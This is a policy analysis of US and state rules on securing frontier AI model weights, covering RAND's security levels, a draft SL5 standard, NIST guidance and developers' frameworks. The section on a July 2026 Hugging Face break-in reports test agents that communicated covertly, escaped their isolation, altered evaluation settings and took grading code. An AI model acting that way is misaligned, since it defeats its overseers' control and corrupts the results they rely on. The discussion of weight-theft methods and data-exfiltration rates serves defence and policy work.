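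The Defense Production Act is the most promising of those laws. Biden's 2023 reporting requirement relied on it, but a company can answer all the government's questions without changing its security practices. The Act also lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, so the Pentagon could demand priority for a model that runs on isolated servers. The security terms would cover the model the Pentagon bought, as in any defence contract.

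A more ambitious President might use the Act's power over scarce materials to allocate AI chips only to companies that meet a security standard, which would be a new use of the law. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market.

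The scope of all these powers depends on the meaning of "national defense", as the Mercatus Center points out. The statutory definition is broad and includes homeland security, so a court might accept that protecting advanced models qualifies. But even Biden's reporting requirement divided a House committee in March 2024 over whether it was an illegal abuse of power, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Trump administration threatened wider use in February 2026, when the Defense Secretary said he would invoke the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legality of such an order depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides.

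Emergency powers are a poorer fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. A developer that stores its weights on its own American servers may have no foreign party to deal with. The Act also bars controls on "informational materials", which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a problem for any attempt to restrict AI models under the Act. A Lawfare article on whether a President could make model reviews compulsory dismisses this Act and the Communications Act of 1934 fairly quickly, which leaves the Defense Production Act.

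According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to model weights probably counts as a release of technology. Export controls therefore offer a firmer legal basis for protecting weights than for the June letter to Anthropic, but they would still give Commerce no authority over a developer's American staff.

These limits don't explain why the order recommends no specific security practices, because Trump could have asked NIST to write a voluntary framework for AI developers without any new law. President Obama ordered one for critical infrastructure in February 2013, after Congress had failed to pass a bill on its security. NIST published that framework a year later, with a detailed list of security outcomes and references to technical standards for achieving them. Trump knew of it, because he ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017.

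### What a statute allowed after the Colonial Pipeline attack

The federal response to the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline shows what an agency can do when Congress has already given it the power. On May 7, criminals encrypted the company's business computers after getting in through an old remote access account that needed only a password. Colonial shut down its pipeline, which carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel, for several days.

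The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security. Until then it had relied on voluntary guidelines, but a 2001 statute lets it issue a security directive immediately, without public notice or comment, if it decides that transport security requires one. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it.

TSA issued its first directive three weeks after the attack. It required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines. A second directive in July required specific measures, such as password rules and deadlines for installing software patches.

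The operators objected that some of these measures suited office computers better than the equipment that runs a pipeline, where an update at the wrong moment can stop the flow of fuel. In July 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive to require results instead of specific measures. Operators had to separate their networks so that the pipeline could keep running if an intruder got into the office systems. They also had to control access, monitor for intrusions and fix dangerous flaws promptly. Each company proposed its own measures in a plan, which it had to follow once TSA approved it.

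No agency has comparable power over AI developers. If a foreign government stole a frontier model tomorrow, CISA could not respond as TSA did.

### A preference against regulation

Order 14409 opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the order's history suggests that the President meant this.

On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an earlier draft of the order the next day. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing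 and help China catch up. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the draft.

Trump signed the order twelve days later. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. The law firm Jones Walker calls this cut "a tell" that officials saw the review as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. That reading may go too far, because the classified review itself survived (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026), and an administration that saw no value in it could have dropped it.

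The leaked draft probably contained no security practices for the industry to have removed, since Frazier and Rozenshtein's summary mentions none for developers. The President withdrew that draft even though it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, so he was unlikely to welcome a list of controls for the same companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that voluntary measures are the "ceiling" of this administration's policy.

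Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, gave the clearest official explanation two months after the signing. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he told a security conference that the administration had been "very intentional about not wanting the bureaucrats to define this space". He argued that frequent conversations between officials and AI executives would prevent more crises than regulation would. Alm was talking about AI risk in general, so his remarks support this explanation but do not prove that anyone considered security practices for the order and rejected them.

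The administration has kept the bulk data rule, with CISA's list of technical controls, so it does not oppose every specific security rule. But that rule protects Americans' data in dealings with hostile countries, which is politically easier than telling American companies how to run their laboratories.

Another theory is that vague rules suit both the White House and the largest companies. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the administration likes to keep wide discretion and bypass formal rulemaking, and that large companies with good access to officials may gain more from this than from comprehensive regulation. The government's conduct fits the theory. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) also sees oversight moving towards existing powers and informal requests, such as the one that delayed GPT-5.6. But officials improvising under pressure could act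 the same way, so the conduct doesn't prove the motive.

### An order about other people's software

Order 14409 was a response to models that can find and exploit software flaws much faster than people can, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed officials in April. Arnold & Porter explains that only a few companies then had access to the most capable systems, and they had agreed to restrict their use. The order was meant to prepare for the time when criminals would have similar tools, so it concentrates on patches, federal networks and early access to models.

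This reason explains the order's contents well, but it is also an argument for protecting developers. The few companies with access can keep their promises only while nobody steals the weights. A thief with a copy of Mythos would have the tool the drafters feared, perhaps years before criminals could build one. The order's policy statement does mention theft. The drafters may have left the subject to the memorandum Trump signed three days later, which offered developers help with security but set no standard for them.

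The aim of the June order can't explain the later documents. The summer's escapes made the danger of weak containment plain, but the administration responded with another voluntary document, the September accord. If it had only overlooked developers' own security in June, it could have corrected that in September, so a preference for voluntary measures better explains the later documents.

### The unpublished framework

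The framework that agencies finished in August may name specific practices. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would see the details. Axios expected the framework to include cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements for the government's access to models. This is weak evidence of rules for developers, because the description almost exactly follows the order's wording, which is most naturally read as binding the government.

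The government can give companies detailed security requirements without making them public. TSA treated much of its July 2021 directive as sensitive and did not publish it in full, but it gave pipeline operators exact instructions. The AI framework could do the same for the companies that join. Officials have also become more secretive about AI testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

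Two outside assessments suggest that the framework contains little on this subject. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, concludes from press leaks that the framework leaves out many core safety concerns. A columnist at Semafor thinks the government isn't hiding much because the science of testing models is too young, and compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to become safe. But neither assessment is based on the framework's text, and both mainly concern model testing, not the security of the companies that build the models.

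### Standards and staff

In June 2026, there was no settled standard for AI developers that the drafters could cite. NIST's security guidance for AI systems was still partly in draft, and RAND's security levels had no official status. But the drafters had usable material, such as the security conditions in the abandoned Diffusion Rule. The order could also have set a deadline for a new standard, as it did for the classified test of models' hacking ability.

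The agencies were short of staff. CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 a year later. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, whereas Britain had started its own institute with £100 million. The order relied partly on the US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme that had hired only ten people by the time the order was signed, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could review every model submitted under the 90-day plan, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months.

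However, it takes far fewer people to write a standard than to enforce one. GAO found that TSA's pipeline security branch had between one and 14 staff from 2010 to 2018, yet after the Colonial attack TSA produced specific measures in about ten weeks, with help from CISA. Staff shortages would be a good reason not to promise inspections of every developer, but they are a poor reason to omit even a recommendation that two people approve each transfer of weights. The October guidance on test environments suggests that the agencies could be specific when they chose to.

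### Was it right to leave out the detail?

A reasonable defence of the order is that any list would soon have been out of date. Alm told the conference that "even the smartest people in the world" don't know where AI is going. A list from June 2026 would probably not have included searching for hidden channels between agents, which the agencies advised developers to do in October after the summer's escapes. Companies may also spend their effort on satisfying an official list instead of dealing with newer threats. A list can also be impractical, as when TSA's first attempt imposed some measures that the operators could not sensibly follow.

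But TSA responded to that problem by changing the form of its requirements after a year of experience with the first version, and it kept them binding. An order for AI developers could have required results from the start, or told NIST to revise its practices every six months. Some precautions also go out of date slowly, such as limiting who can copy a valuable file, which was good advice long before language models existed.

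Omitting specific practices doesn't necessarily give companies more freedom, either. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Lennett that open-ended orders can give officials more ways to control model security and much else. A developer can show that it has complied with a published list, but not with an official's unstated expectations. The need for flexibility is therefore a good argument against putting a long, fixed list in the order itself, but a much weaker one against a short standard that an agency keeps up to date.

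### What disclosure would settle

Several of these explanations may be true at once. The documents that would separate them mostly exist already, or probably do.

| Explanation | Support in the public record | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited legal authority | Strong for the lack of duties, weak for the lack of recommendations | The Justice Department's legal review of the drafts |
| Preference against regulation | Strong, though officials have spoken only in general terms | Agencies' comments on the drafts, which would show whether anyone proposed security practices and who refused |
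| A different aim | Strong for Order 14409, weak for the September documents | The same comments, and the instructions given to the drafters |
| Details in the secret framework | Conjecture | The framework, and any agreements that companies have signed under it |
| No standard and too few staff | The shortages are real, but nothing public connects them to the drafting | NIST's and CISA's advice to the White House in spring 2026 |

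The framework would be the easiest to release, since the White House could publish its security terms and keep the classified tests secret. The drafting history will be harder to get, because agencies can withhold internal advice under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Act doesn't cover the President's closest staff. Their records generally stay closed to public requests until at least five years after a President leaves office, so unless Congress obtains them sooner, the full answer may not come out until the 2030s.

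## What would a specific standard contain, and do developers meet it?

RAND published a detailed, graded list of security measures for AI developers in 2024, and an industry group with members from Anthropic and OpenAI drafted a stricter set in March 2026. NIST's work on such measures is mostly unfinished. The leading developers promise some of the measures in the RAND and industry lists, but outsiders can check few of those promises. The escapes of summer 2026 showed that containment at several companies was poor.

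### RAND's five levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting out-of-date software, tricking an employee out of a password or finding a second, less protected copy. Others include bribing staff, placing a spy as a job applicant, reading the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, and military takeover. RAND generally included a method only if it found evidence that someone had used it in the real world.

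The experts then rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and other attackers in the lowest three classes, but within reach of capable states. A company that plans only for criminals may overlook those eight. Extra spending in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, since a better firewall won't stop a bribed engineer.

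Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | A second login factor; a record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; encryption keys in a dedicated system; outside security reviews |
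| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Separate devices for weights; approval by several people for sensitive access; a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; no personal devices near the weights; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

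The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who breaks one still faces the others. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 needs four and SL5 needs eight.

The scale includes some federal standards. SP 800-171, the Pentagon's baseline for contractors, is one of the requirements for SL3, and FedRAMP High is one of the requirements for SL4. A defence contractor that applied SP 800-171 to its weights would therefore meet only part of SL3.

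SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, so someone who controls the rest of the server can't read it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step towards protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024. Off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

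The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some said a company could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A regulator could adopt most of SL2 without much technical controversy, but for SL4 it would have to choose between conflicting expert views.

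RAND meant the levels as guidance, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They cover theft of the weights but not tampering or containment. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scale to training methods, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining five parallel levels of protection.

### A first draft of SL5

A non-profit called the SL5 Task Force has been working on the top level, SL5, since March 2025. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, said the group had about 40 people from across the industry and wanted American developers to be able to deploy SL5 within three years. The group has since grown, and its target is now 2028 or 2029. By then, it aims for companies to be able to switch on the full protections within six months of deciding to.

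The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, up to $1 billion and several years. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though that doesn't mean they endorse the whole draft.

Under the draft, a developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights sit in "enclaves" within that network, each inside a single building. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed can run in an enclave, so a researcher can't write new code and immediately try it on the weights. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and nobody may be in one alone.

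These measures would change how companies work. The draft bars direct network links between enclaves and requires staff to move large files on encrypted drives. Developers now sometimes spread a training run over several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that the draft might make this impossible.

Some of the protections don't exist yet. Current commercial AI chips lack features the draft requires, and chip makers take years to add them. Nobody can reliably detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. The group is also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare, so developers couldn't comply with a law that imposed SL5 at short notice.

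The draft treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself outside the developer's systems as a kind of insider, and many of the measures that stop a spy would also stop the model. But this version has no measures designed specifically for such a model, which is a serious omission after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach the level.

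### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST is the obvious body to turn this material into an official standard. FedRAMP already takes its controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and the SL5 draft is written as an "overlay" on that catalogue, NIST's term for a supplement that adapts the general controls to a particular kind of system.

In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of AI overlays, including one for AI developers. By October 20, 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), had been retitled to comply with the President's September order on terminology, but it still listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies and has little to do with protecting a frontier model.

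NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The part for developers would, "resources pending", link SP 800-53 to existing guidance on AI (NIST, 2025). Even finished overlays would be optional, and organisations could adopt "as many – or as few" suggestions as they liked.

The Cyber AI Profile is further along. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues) applies NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework, first written for critical infrastructure under President Obama, to AI. The profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and defence against attackers who use AI, so only part of it concerns a developer's own security. NIST took comments on the preliminary draft until January 30, 2026, and planned to use them in "the next and final version".

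CAISI's main guidance for developers is also a draft. Its predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, published a second version of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration, and NIST still called it a draft in October 2026. NIST has also asked the public how to secure AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies in March.

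Two documents are finished, and both are voluntary. NIST's 2024 guide to secure development practices for generative AI includes advice on protecting weights. The October 2026 guidance covers test environments.

CAISI's model testing doesn't fill the gap either. CAISI announced new testing agreements with developers in May, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the standards for those tests were unclear. Devin Lynch, a former White House cybersecurity official, wrote that CAISI would have to "define, and publish, what it's testing for".

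### From "appropriate" to clauses that someone can test

Executive Order 14409 mentions "appropriate" cybersecurity protections for models that developers show to the government. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports a few details of what this means in the unpublished framework. During the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Fortune takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the framework's terms for companies are stricter than the order's. But "limited" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", since it could mean ten people or a thousand.

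A testable clause specifies what the company must do and what an inspector can check. The clauses below are invented, based on RAND's levels, the SL5 draft and the October guidance, and the numbers are only examples.

| Subject | Invented clause | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "No more than 50 named people may open or copy the weights. The system shall refuse any copy that two of them have not approved." | Compare the list with the system's settings, then try to make a copy with one approval |
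| Encryption | "The developer shall encrypt every stored copy with a federally validated module and keep the keys on separate hardware." | Search the servers for unencrypted copies and look up the module's certificate |
| Insider screening | "Before anyone gains access to the weights, the developer shall check the person's record and interview references. It shall repeat the check every two years." | Pick names from the access list and ask for their files |
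| Outbound data | "Hardware shall limit all data leaving the systems that hold the weights, so that a full copy would take at least 90 days to send." | Send a dummy file and time it |
| Containment | "A model under test for hacking ability shall have no route to the internet or to the company's other systems. A named person outside the test team shall be able to stop the test within 15 minutes." | Try to get out before the test starts, and hold a surprise drill |
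| Outside testing | "Each year an independent team with access to the system's design shall try to steal a dummy model. The developer shall fix serious weaknesses within 30 days and report them to CISA." | Read the team's report and repeat the attacks that worked |

The developer in the earlier example, which stores unencrypted weights on a server that 2,000 employees can access, would violate at least the first two clauses, and an inspector could confirm this in an afternoon.

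The limit of 50 people would be the most contested number. A company could reasonably object that hundreds of its researchers need to work with the model. RAND proposes letting most of them use it through restricted software that runs experiments but can't copy the weights. Those researchers wouldn't count toward the limit, because the clause counts only people who can open or copy the weights.

The two-approval rule fails if both approvers are disloyal. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the pairs, and the SL5 draft requires one approver to come from its most thoroughly vetted group. That draft sorts staff into five tiers, each with closer monitoring and deeper background checks than the one below. At the top tier, the company interviews the employee and their references, and may restrict which jobs the employee takes after leaving. Even so, the government's offer in Memorandum 11 to help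 with vetting could help a developer more than a stricter clause would.

Encrypting stored copies of a model's weights doesn't protect the weights in use, because ordinary chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use, though Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for part of that protection.

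The outside test checks whether the other measures work together. RAND's SL3 requires a well-funded, elite external team that can see the company's design and code and also tests what an insider could do. The invented clause doesn't punish a company when the team succeeds, because punishment would lead companies to look for less competent testers.

### What a limit on outbound data can do

Model weights are large, which helps the defender because they take a long time to send over a slow connection. Sending one terabyte of weights (8 trillion bits) takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a normal speed inside a data centre, but about 93 days at one megabit per second.

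A security team has little chance of noticing and stopping a theft in 13 minutes, but even a fairly slow team should have a chance in 93 days. The limit also works when nobody has noticed the intruder, provided it is built into hardware that the intruder can't reconfigure.

If ten connections each allow one megabit per second, though, a thief who uses all of them needs only nine days. The thief could also shrink the file first by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. That would cut the time over a single connection from 93 days to about 23, usually with some loss of quality. A good clause would therefore limit the combined rate of all outgoing connections and base that limit on the smallest version of the model worth stealing.

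Customers' traffic is a bigger problem. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 English words a second, enough to show answers to about 2,000 people at once at ten words a second each. A popular chatbot may have thousands of times as many users. Servers with that much outgoing traffic could send a terabyte quickly, perhaps hidden among the answers. The limit protects the weights only if they are much larger than the output that has to leave, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state explicitly. A company whose model doesn't meet this condition needs other controls.

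One proposal is to keep a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and send out only the result. This would help a research cluster more than a public service, but the public service usually runs on the same weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about output limits generally. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate use.

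A limit on outbound data also does nothing about several other risks:

- An insider can carry the weights out, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.
- A ten-page description of a training method takes less than a second to send, even at one megabit per second.
- A competitor can train an imitation on answers it has bought as an ordinary customer.
- An attacker who wants to corrupt the model sends data in, not out.
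- An AI agent can attack another company's network with a few short commands.

### What the developers promise

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frontier AI frameworks, and California and the European Union now have rules about such documents. The frameworks differ most in how clearly they describe the attacker.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends protection around SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, rising to around SL4 for models that could automate AI research. But Google treats some of these measures as recommendations to the whole industry, arguing that one company's precautions achieve little if its rivals leave similar models exposed.

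Anthropic has published the most detail about its security measures. In May 2025 it applied a stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave its systems, though it did not publish the limit. It expected the limit to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before anyone noticed.

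OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and lists practices such as restricted access, layered defences and independent audits. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI blocked outside connections by default, used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms and told staff only about projects they worked on.

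xAI and Meta have promised less. xAI's August 2025 framework describes its security standards as "appropriate" and sufficient to stop a motivated thief who isn't working for a state. Meta's February 2025 framework restricts its most dangerous models to a small number of experts and promises protection against theft as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. It would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise with that second condition.

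Companies can also change their promises. About a week before Anthropic applied its stricter standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", a group that included employees with lasting access to systems that process the weights. SL3 is supposed to stop disloyal employees, so on this point Anthropic's standard fell short of SL3. There is a case for the change, because a company shouldn't promise protection it can't deliver.

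In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework again, separating what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It said that some protections were beyond any single company and cited RAND's view that SL5 would need government help. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies' concern about competition is reasonable, since strict security slows research and customers rarely pay for it. But commitments that depend on what competitors do become less reliable as competition intensifies.

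None of these frameworks gives the number of people who can copy the weights, the maximum speed of outgoing data or the result of an attempt to steal a dummy model. An outsider therefore can't tell whether any of the five companies meets the hypothetical clauses on access, outbound data or outside testing.

Outside assessments don't establish whether developers meet such a standard. Several developers hold ordinary security certificates, but the audits for these mainly cover systems that handle customers' data. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+ in its December 2025 safety index. The index graded safety in general, largely from published documents and companies' own answers. RAND wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels for training methods, but this is an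 informed guess and concerns only the easier measures.

### Thefts, leaks and unauthorised access

No theft of a closed model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never been made public.

RAND counted one certain and one arguable case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Better defences at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented either leak, because the companies had given the file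 to outsiders. They could instead have kept the models on company servers and let outsiders use them there. The early partners in Executive Order 14409 raise the same issue, which is a good reason to put security conditions on them too.

Intruders have also taken information about how models work. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. Encrypting weights and limiting outbound data would not have prevented the theft. Separate discussion groups for sensitive projects might have reduced the loss, and a duty to report would at least have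 required OpenAI to tell the government.

Suppliers have been another weak point. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied names, email addresses and other details of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed its web traffic. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems. The group could use the model but is not known to have obtained its weights. The measure most relevant to both cases is RAND's SL3 requirement that a developer's suppliers have security to match its own.

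### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented failure of containment. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from one another. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing the answers.

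OpenAI's own research computers were also affected. On July 19, five agents drew on the work of others to run commands on them, according to a company account that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November. The agents changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private code used to grade it. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California has since sued the company over it.

Most of the protections in RAND's scale would have helped little here, because nobody was trying to steal weights. The agents didn't need a stolen password or a bribed employee to get started, since OpenAI itself had set them to work. Their messages and commands would have fit easily within a limit of one megabit per second.

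The invented containment clause fits this case better. Someone who tried to get out of the test environment before the test began might have found a route the agents later used. Real separation between agents would also have helped, because an agent that can't leave notes for others has to find every step alone. METR's findings suggest why developers should search for such hidden channels, as the October guidance tells them to.

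OpenAI has admitted that it could have reacted sooner, so the ability to stop a test within 15 minutes might have limited the damage. But someone would have had to notice the problem first. Developers rely heavily on other AI systems to watch their agents, and the agents in this case could change settings on OpenAI's own machines. RAND's SL4 would protect monitoring logs in hardware. This measure is meant to guard against foreign spies, but it would also give a human supervisor a record that the agents couldn't easily alter.

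## Do state and European rules fill the gap?

State and European rules fill part of the gap. California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they protect their model weights and to follow what they publish. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 2027. None of the three states requires specific practices. European Union law goes further by requiring adequate security for the most capable models on the European market, and an official code lists specific measures. But the European Commission gained the power to punish breaches only in August 2026.

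### The three state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's 2023 order. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all qualify.

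A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects. One is its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. This includes tampering and theft, but not the security of training methods, code or user data. The framework must also cover the risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, which is the closest this duty comes to containment.

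SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased". The sensible reading is that a commercial chatbot's weights remain unreleased while they stay on the company's servers, even if millions of people use the chatbot. However, a company could argue that the word covers only models it hasn't launched yet. The duty would then end at launch, although the weights would still be just as worth stealing.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this but requires the company to describe its practices "in detail". On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (Levi,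 Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares all three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
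| Time to report if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| State body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

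Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in the California and New York acts apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that ignored these duties would face no fine under either.

### A duty to keep one's own promises

Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The company therefore chooses its own security practices, and the state can enforce them.

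The developer with the open server could probably comply by publishing the statement "only authorised employees can access our weights", since it has authorised all 2,000 of them. A rival that promises two people will approve every transfer would be in breach if it let one engineer skip the step once, even though its security is much better.

The law thus gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A company can also weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it can redact details that would help an attacker. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the framework duty covers.

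Publication still has some value because customers, investors and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company that lowers its standards has to explain why publicly. Companies must also describe how they incorporate national standards, so they will have to address NIST's guidance for AI developers once NIST finishes it. Outsiders have already begun checking compliance. In February 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and that OpenAI denied the allegation.

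New York and Illinois each make it a little harder for developers to be vague. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements. It could perhaps require companies to publish how many people can copy their weights, but it probably couldn't limit that number, because its powers under the act concern information. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check each large developer's compliance every year. The auditor would catch the rival's skipped approval, but could only confirm that the open-server developer gives 2,000 employees access, as its framework allows.

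### Which incidents a company must report

In all three states, the theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe as the laws define one. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, these laws would not require the company to report the theft until it caused such harm.

The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed the same weakness. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. The article also says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

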